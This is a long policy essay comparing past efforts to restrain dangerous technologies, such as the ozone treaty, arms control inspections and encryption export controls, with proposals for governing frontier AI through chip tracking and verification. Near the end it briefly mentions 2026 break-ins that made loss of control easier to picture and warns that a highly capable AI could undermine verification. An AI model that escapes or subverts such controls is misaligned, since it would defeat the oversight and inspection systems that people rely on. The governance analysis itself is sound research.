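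The 2023 letter had less agreement behind it than Berg's committee did. The committee had named particular experiments and the harm each might do, while the letter covered every AI system above a certain level and dangers ranging from propaganda to losing control of civilisation. Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, objected that the letter exaggerated hypothetical harms.

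It was also unclear how much anyone could learn in six months. Under the letter's proposal, companies would use the time to write shared safety rules, but the models of 2023 may have been too weak to learn much from, as Amodei has argued. Biologists had faced a similar problem in 1975. As Fredrickson points out, the experiments they had stopped were the ones that could show whether the danger was real. They solved it by resuming work under strict containment and relaxing the rules as evidence came in. That depended on a funder that could enforce the rules, and AI companies had no such funder.

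## What do successful cases of restraint have in common?

A funder can make scientists hold back, but countries have no such funder, so governments that want to stop a harmful technology worldwide have to give each other different reasons to join the effort. They did this most successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries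 to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol has halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). A UN assessment published in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) points out that the treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

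In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on guesses about many future decades. But even if the estimated benefits were ten times too high, the country had good reason to act whatever others did, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has good reason not to act.

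A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. DuPont opposed limits for years but in 1986 began to support an international agreement. It was working on substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and would sell only if a rule stopped its rivals from selling CFCs.

Other countries had less to gain and more reason to free ride. A country that stayed out might have expected to win customers as members closed their factories. The protocol prevented this by banning members from trading CFCs with outsiders, and later from buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to sell, which gave them more reason to join too. The economist Scott Barrett sees the trade ban and the firm limits that tightened over time as a main lesson of the treaty, according to Inside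 Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and both countries joined within two years.

Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol had weaknesses. Negotiators set most of the limits before agreeing on a procedure for dealing with violators, and by then countries that feared strong penalties would accept only a mild one. Russia kept making CFCs in the 1990s and stopped only in response to outside money and threats to its trade. Using air samples rather than factory inspections, scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

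### Why climate agreements have achieved less

Governments hoped to repeat the Montreal Protocol's success with greenhouse gases. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) describes the agreement as a model for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which also set targets and timetables. But the United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew after missing its target, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 50% higher than in 1997.

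Sunstein (2019) notes that greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can make much progress against either alone. Since both problems share these features, the cost of stopping better explains why the ozone treaty worked and the climate treaty didn't. Giving up CFCs means changing refrigerators and spray cans, while giving up coal, oil and gas means rebuilding a country's power stations, its transport and much of its industry.

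Kyoto also gave countries little reason to join or comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) thought Kyoto's limits were too generous, but that tighter ones would achieve no more unless a treaty enforced both participation and compliance. If only members face penalties, a country can avoid them by staying out. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Barrett ran an experiment in which people played a game based on the agreement, and concluded that it does not give countries enough assurance that others will do their part. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States left the agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026.

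Copying the trade ban in a climate treaty would be difficult. Members of the ozone treaty could refuse to buy an outsider's CFCs at little cost to themselves, but most of what a country exports takes fossil fuels to make, and a threat to stop buying all of it would be hard to believe. Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate, linked agreements on particular gases and industries. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which Barrett co-wrote, later proposed tying access to trade in each industry to that industry's obligations.

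Some evidence supports this narrower approach. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and more than 160 countries have ratified the change. *Environmental cooperation* (Sandler, 2017) also contrasts a successful European agreement on sulphur pollution with the slower progress of one on nitrogen oxides. Much of the sulphur came from power stations, which governments owned or could regulate, while much of the nitrogen oxide came from millions of vehicles.

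### When inspectors learn too much

Weapons inspections, unlike air samples, may reveal much about a country's defences beyond the weapons being counted. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms, because inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war.

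Suppose a state has promised not to build a weapon and is considering building it in secret. A year of secret work costs it *k* and has a probability *p* of producing the weapon. Having the weapon would be worth *G* more to the state than the punishment for cheating. Keeping the agreement earns it a reward of up to *S*, which the two sides can afford because they avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. It loses this reward if the work succeeds, because the new weapon soon becomes known. It also loses the reward if the work fails but the other side detects it, which happens with probability *t*. Leaving out the small discount for waiting a year, the state keeps its promise if

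[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

Take *p* = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *S* = 5. If *G* is 30, the right-hand side is 2, and inspections must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If *G* is 45, they must catch two-thirds. Now suppose any inspections that catch more than half would also reveal enough to make attacking the state more attractive than keeping the agreement. An agreement is then possible for the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was cheating, Coe and Vaynman show that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

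Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security service that both guarded him and hid weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened everything safely. They are persuasive about why Saddam refused, but they may be too confident about the war, since some American leaders had other reasons to want him gone.

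Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. They never managed to limit their armies and air forces, and those limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

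Better methods can verify compliance while revealing fewer secrets. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, but did not reveal the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using inspectors from a third party that both sides trust, and improving satellites and other sensors that work from outside. They expect open societies to find agreement easier, because less of what an inspector might see is secret.

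A technology is harder to inspect when its military and civilian uses are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also harder to inspect when armed forces and the economy use it widely, because a close look then exposes many other secrets. Researchers classified 24 weapons technologies by these two features and found a fairly consistent pattern.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
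|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: detailed inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Satellites are an example of a technology that became harder to control. In the mid-1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise one carrying a bomb, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused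 but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

The researchers already knew which negotiations had succeeded when they classified the technologies, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is. But hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain why the space talks failed, because the same two governments agreed to detailed missile inspections in 1987.

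### Does compliance mean that a treaty worked?

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s some scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement, and that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of money and skills. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They compared this to a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

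States also choose what to promise, and they may avoid promises they would be tempted to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. The threat of a punishment lasting two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as cuts get deeper.

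Some researchers have doubted that the ozone treaty made countries cut CFCs much more than they would have anyway. Most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it, and a 1994 study these researchers quote suggested that it might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". Barrett wrote that same year that the treaty might not have increased the world's net benefits substantially, though he now treats it as an example for others. The doubt is reasonable for the rich countries that signed in 1987, which might have cut CFCs anyway. It is weaker for what followed, because China and India would have had much less reason to give up a cheap chemical without the treaty's fund and trade rules.

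Trade agreements fit the theory better. As the rules grew stricter, governments also made punishment easier. Under the old system a country could block a ruling against itself, but since 1995 the World Trade Organization has been able to authorise retaliation unless every member objects. The theory does not easily explain the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, which made deep cuts without special penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was ending, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties.

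They also give a less favourable account of the naval treaties. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of. A spy can easily see a battleship but may not be able to tell how much it weighs. Even perfect detection would not deter violations if the other side did not respond to them.

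The broadest statistical test of whether treaties work appeared in 2022. Steven Hoffman and his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that only about 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

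Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. But few treaties had enforcement. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports it in nine of the 20 treaties on trade and finance, two of the five on the environment and none of the other 28. Since the finding excludes trade and finance, it seems to depend on only the two environmental treaties.

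An average that shows no effect can also hide some treaties that work, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Fuhrmann and Lupu found did reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons. The effect of a treaty that every country has joined is hard to measure, because there are no outsiders for comparison. And the result for transparency is weak evidence about arms inspections, since a government's report on its own human rights record is very different from a foreign officer counting missiles. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence. Their study is a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty changes much by itself, but it doesn't show how a particular treaty with inspectors and penalties would do.

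### Do disasters bring agreement?

The Cuban missile crisis supports the common view that governments act on a danger only after a disaster, but earlier talks also helped. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* credits the crisis with the first impetus for real nuclear arms control, and the hotline and the partial test ban followed within a year. The United States and the Soviet Union had already been discussing a test ban for about five years, so they had something to sign once their leaders were frightened.

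The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed on two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them. Both cost little to join. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding rule that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors, which would have cost much more. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force.

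COVID-19 was a much larger disaster. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused nearly 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in its first two years. Countries began negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States, which was leaving the WHO. They postponed the most disputed question, which was how countries that share samples of a dangerous virus would get the resulting vaccines and drugs. The agreement could not open for signature until they settled that question.

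*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most tools for checking countries' preparations for pandemics have been voluntary or based on self-reporting. It classes the new agreement as "soft" law, which it says can still change behaviour if countries monitor it well. Every government had experienced the danger of a pandemic first-hand, but that did not persuade them to accept strong outside checks. During the pandemic, some had refused to share data, vaccines or drugs.

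The Option Space, a newsletter that compared several such crises, argues that cooperation depends on certain conditions existing before the crisis, and that without them even a severe incident may lead to a poor response. The test ban fits this argument well. Governments can also act without a disaster. They agreed to limit CFCs before anyone could identify a single death caused by damage to the ozone layer.

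### Blinding lasers and encryption software

In 1995, after a campaign by the International Committee of the Red Cross, governments agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. By then, a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States had been developing portable ones. The ban has no inspectors or penalties, yet no army is publicly known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

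Armies gave up little, because they can disable an enemy soldier in many other ways and they kept the lasers they use to aim weapons, measure distances and dazzle sensors. Many governments also feared that their own soldiers would come home blind. The ban was therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, but it probably had some effect, because at least two countries had been close to fielding the weapons.

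Controls on encryption failed even though a powerful government enforced them. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can read it. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student broke one such message in eight days by trying keys until one worked.

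By then strong encryption had already spread. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and people abroad scanned it into their computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The United States lifted most of its export controls on encryption the following year.

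Export controls on encryption lacked nearly everything that had helped the ozone treaty. Anyone could copy the software at no cost, online shops needed it to protect their customers, and foreign companies were happy to sell it. Many computer scientists thought that weak encryption was the real danger, and they turned out to be partly right. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption. RAND urges caution about using encryption governance as a model for AI that is widely accessible and could do great harm.

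### Comparing the cases

The choice of cases affects any comparison, and people looking for lessons usually study agreements that exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), for example, covers agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It includes violations, but a study of agreements leaves out negotiations that collapsed and weapons that nobody tried to limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that most arming has happened without any agreed limit. Bans also succeed more easily when few want the weapon, so a list of successful bans will contain many weapons of little value.

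The table includes some failures and partial successes. "Substitutes" means other ways to get what the technology provided.

| Case | Danger agreed? | Military or commercial value | Number of actors | Can outsiders check? | Substitutes | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Mostly | Moderate | Few producers | Yes, by air samples and trade records | Good | Trade ban, aid | Production nearly ended |
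| Climate agreements | Widely | Very high | Very many | Mostly | Costly at first | Very weak | Emissions still high |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | High | Dozens of possible states | Yes, with gaps | Allies' protection | Sanctions, uneven | Nine nuclear states |
| US–Soviet missile limits | Partly | Very high | Two | Yes, increasingly | Few | Threat to build more | Large cuts, now expired |
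| Chemical weapons ban | Yes | Falling | Many | Yes | Other weapons | Trade limits, weak against strong states | Declared stocks gone, some attacks |
| Biological weapons ban | Yes | Seemed low | Many | Hardly | Other weapons | Almost none | One huge known violation |
| Nuclear operators (INPO) | Yes | High | Dozens of companies | Yes, by peers and a regulator | None needed | Insurance, regulator | Much safer plants |
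| Recombinant DNA pause | Suspected | Low at first | Few laboratories | Partly, by colleagues | Other experiments | None at first | Kept for seven months |
| Blinding laser ban | Yes | Low | Few | Mainly after use | Other weapons | None | No known large-scale use |
| Encryption controls | No | High | Very many | No | Foreign products | Licences, prosecution | Abandoned |

The scores are rough, and hindsight can make people seem to have agreed about a danger more than they did. Even so, agreement does not seem to be enough, because governments broadly agree about the danger of climate change and still have not cut emissions enough. Verification is not always necessary either. States accepted the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers without it because they thought they were giving up little.

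When the technology was valuable, the more successful arrangements all let outsiders detect cheating and gave the parties something to lose if they cheated. Countries that broke the ozone treaty risked losing trade and aid, nuclear operators faced pressure from their insurer and regulator, and each superpower could build more missiles if the other cheated. Detecting and deterring cheating was easier when there were few actors. Substitutes helped most when a company or country could earn money from them, as DuPont did.

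A weapon's value can also rise after a ban. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. The rule was easy to accept in peacetime, but submarines that followed it in war had to surface, giving up their main advantage and exposing themselves to attack. Germany abandoned the rule soon after war began in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

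## How does AI differ from technologies that were controlled before?

People who propose ways to control dangerous AI seem to borrow more from nuclear history than from any other source. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history and sorts them by the problem each tries to solve. Some study the first years of the atomic age, when governments faced a new kind of weapon. Others apply ideas such as deterrence to the rivalry between states, look for models for international agreements, or take lessons from the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

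The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, despite its tight security. He concludes that developers can't leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would get hold of the key ideas and be close behind. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, no country dares to race for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

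Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress the idea's limits. Critics say that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that software is harder to find than uranium, and that companies lead the research. They add that experts disagree about the danger and that progress is fast and unpredictable.

### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the best model depends on what AI turns out to be like.

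| If AI is | Closest model | What governments might do |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | Create an international agency that oversees AI and shares its benefits |
| Mostly harmless | The internet | Leave most standards to engineers and companies, and protect privacy |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Work with trusted scientific bodies on shared rules |

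The internet's designers could rely on openness and consensus partly because they initially saw no serious danger to human safety. The main lesson from encryption is that a government that tries to stop software from spreading may damage its own industry and still fail.

AI may fit more than one row of the table at once. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese models and models with public weights are only about eight months behind the frontier. A dangerous ability might therefore start in the first row and move towards the third within a year or two. Genetic engineering may also be a less reassuring precedent than the table suggests. Vermeer did not count it as dual-use at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was already using it in its weapons programme.

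### The main differences

States built the first atomic bombs, while companies build frontier AI. In a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Governments outside the United States have supported "sovereign AI" projects to serve their national interests, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, finds that companies seem to own most of these too.

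Private ownership of AI means that a government has to make promises on behalf of companies that may lobby against those promises. But chemical weapons inspectors have visited private plants since the 1990s, and the American government interrupted access to several companies' models in 2026. Governments also have few owners to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

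The range of profitable uses is probably a bigger obstacle. A country could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but giving up the most capable AI might leave it behind in medicine, software and defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who classified the 24 weapons technologies, associate two features with failed arms control, and AI has both. Its military uses are hard to recognise, and it is spreading through the armed forces and the economy.

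Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a narrower agreement that limited only frontier development could leave much of the industry's business alone. But the same chips can often do both kinds of work, so inspectors would need some way to check the chips that the limit didn't cover.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A spy who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights has the model. Vermeer notes that nuclear secrets leaked irreversibly and that governments concentrated on controlling materials instead. Governments have no equivalent way to stop a model from spreading once its developer has published the weights. Developers can still guard the models they keep private. Running a copy for millions of users takes a great many chips, but a small group may need only a few.

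Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the danger of the bomb was clear after Hiroshima. Vermeer thought in 2024 that scenarios for an AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war. The break-ins of 2026 have since made loss of control easier to picture, though none caused anything like a nuclear disaster. But agreement about the bomb's danger did not lead to quick control. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved at the time thought they couldn't stop it, and governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority.

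Governments may have less time to agree on rules for AI than they had for nuclear weapons. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every seven months. The superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for about three years. If the trend continued for that long, task length would grow about 35-fold, and a rule written for the models at the start of the talks might be useless by the end. Governments can act faster after a shock, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They can also agree on a procedure for updating the limits, as members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone did.

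Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, has no good precedent among the technologies in Vermeer's comparison, which include nuclear weapons. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast cited by IFP, METR projects that AI will automate more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028.

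The effect on the pace of progress is less certain. In August 2026 Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests development is speeding up. IFP notes that even full automation might only sustain the current rate, for example if companies run short of useful data. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a country that breaks an agreement could gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Even the one-month target of nuclear inspectors might be too slow for AI.

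### Are advanced chips like enriched uranium?

AI most resembles nuclear technology in what it takes to build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium. Both require large investments and can lead to useful or harmful products. Quality is also measurable in both, as enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. Inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to find and track.

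Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the main processing parts of their AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that no other manufacturer produces comparable parts in competitive volumes. Epoch AI found that in 2025 those four designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, by value, of the fast memory and specialised packaging that AI chips need.

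The finished chips are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A data centre in Inner Mongolia equipped by Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

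Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. Checks on a few large cloud companies would therefore cover some of the most important AI developers.

The United States already uses chips as a point of control by restricting their export to China. In November 2026 it announced new restrictions meant to stop China from getting American technology through data centres in other countries (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Smugglers get around these controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so even specialists know the number only roughly.

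Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. More seriously, physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in five years, and inspectors watching for clusters of several thousand would miss it. Vermeer warns that controlling the hardware may not work at all if ordinary computers eventually become good enough to build dangerous models.

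Models with public weights weaken the argument further, since anyone with a copy can skip the training. IFP estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, despite the export controls.

Controlling chips therefore works better for slowing the frontier than for stopping an existing ability from spreading. The leading developers still want more computing power each year. In the study that Human Progress quotes, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. A limit on the largest training runs could give everyone else time to prepare before a new ability becomes cheap, but it would not stop the ability from eventually spreading.

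### How could countries check an AI agreement?

An inspector would have to confirm that the declared chips are being used as their owner says, and that there are no large undeclared collections. Nuclear inspectors have similar tasks, but they can weigh and test the material in front of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools.

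*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The table adds other methods governments and researchers have considered.

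| Method | What it could show | Position in December 2026 | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and location checks | Where advanced chips are | Feasible, with serious gaps | Customers and data centre locations |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites, power supplies, secret projects | Available now | Whatever else the agencies discover |
| Visits to data centres | Number of chips and whether they are running | Possible now, but reveal little about their use | Site layout and security |
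| Reports of training runs, with spot checks | Whether a run matches its description | Reports possible now, secure spot checks still research | Training methods, data and models |
| Sensors, network devices and chip features | What kind of work the chips are doing | Mostly research | Data and code, unless the design protects them |
| Outside evaluators | A model's abilities and a developer's safety practices | At work in some companies | Unreleased models and business plans |
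| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false reports | Ready to set up, effectiveness uncertain | Trade and state secrets |

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the location checks most closely. In the system CSET favours, servers at known places send signals to a chip and time the replies to work out the farthest away it could be. Inspectors visit when something looks wrong. CSET thinks this would produce useful leads against smugglers at a feasible cost, but that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings. The checks also don't show what a chip is doing.

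*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips because secret data centres would be difficult to find. Tracking would work best if it began when the chips left the factory, since every untracked chip already in use adds to the uncertainty.

Developers' own reports are easier to collect, but the United Nations' scientific advisers say these reports do not replace outside oversight (United Nations, 2025). Evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic can learn much more than they would from a report. But Anthropic invited them, and a government would find it much harder to give a rival country's experts the same access to a military project.

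Some newer techniques could reduce the need for that access. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party without showing the data. For instance, a developer might prove that its model had passed a safety test while keeping the weights secret. Some recent Nvidia chips support a limited form of this, called confidential computing. The Oxford researchers consider it usable today for work that isn't very sensitive. Protecting a country's most secret AI projects would take much more secure data centres and equipment.

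AI itself might help verify agreements. IFP describes an AI inspector, trusted by both sides, that would examine a developer's confidential systems, report only whether the developer had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both sides would have to be confident that neither had tampered with it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification may be very difficult to protect against highly capable AI working for the other side.

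*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which agreements countries could verify now and which would need preparation. Harack and colleagues thought countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They thought countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed limits on AI weapons would remain difficult to verify even then. The assessment deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

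That effort has only just begun. IFP wrote in August 2026 that none of the main technologies for verifying computing use was mature and that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European researchers, also concluded in November that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

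An agreement reached today would therefore have to be either modest or very intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows what the intrusive version might involve. Inspectors would continuously monitor all declared chip clusters. If they couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. A modest agreement could start with what outsiders can see, which is the lesson War on the Rocks draws from the partial test ban of 1963. Data centres and their power supplies are fairly visible, and an agreement could require owners to produce records of how they used them.

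Baker gives reasons to think states might eventually accept more. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Data centre locations seem no more sensitive. Baker also estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections, though he made this rough estimate in 2023, before much of the recent construction. He recommends starting with a limited system that countries can strengthen quickly if they become more worried. Five years of technical work remain, so governments that wait for an incident before starting would probably have only the intrusive option.

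### Do historical comparisons mislead?

Röhrlich warns that simple analogies get the history wrong as well as the future. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, involved disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, although people often say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. Governments settled it through long political and technical negotiations, adopting the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. If so, AI's blurred lines are less unusual than they seem, but a clever technical scheme is also less likely to get through negotiations unchanged.

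Vermeer quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas, who wrote that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The nuclear age, for example, happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its outcomes were due to good policy and which to luck.

Hatz replies that researchers often compare AI to nuclear technology for purposes that don't require the two to be much alike. They draw on the comparison for precise terms to discuss rivalry and deterrence, and for warnings about approaches that failed. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of the atom in the 1940s. A difference can be useful too, if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

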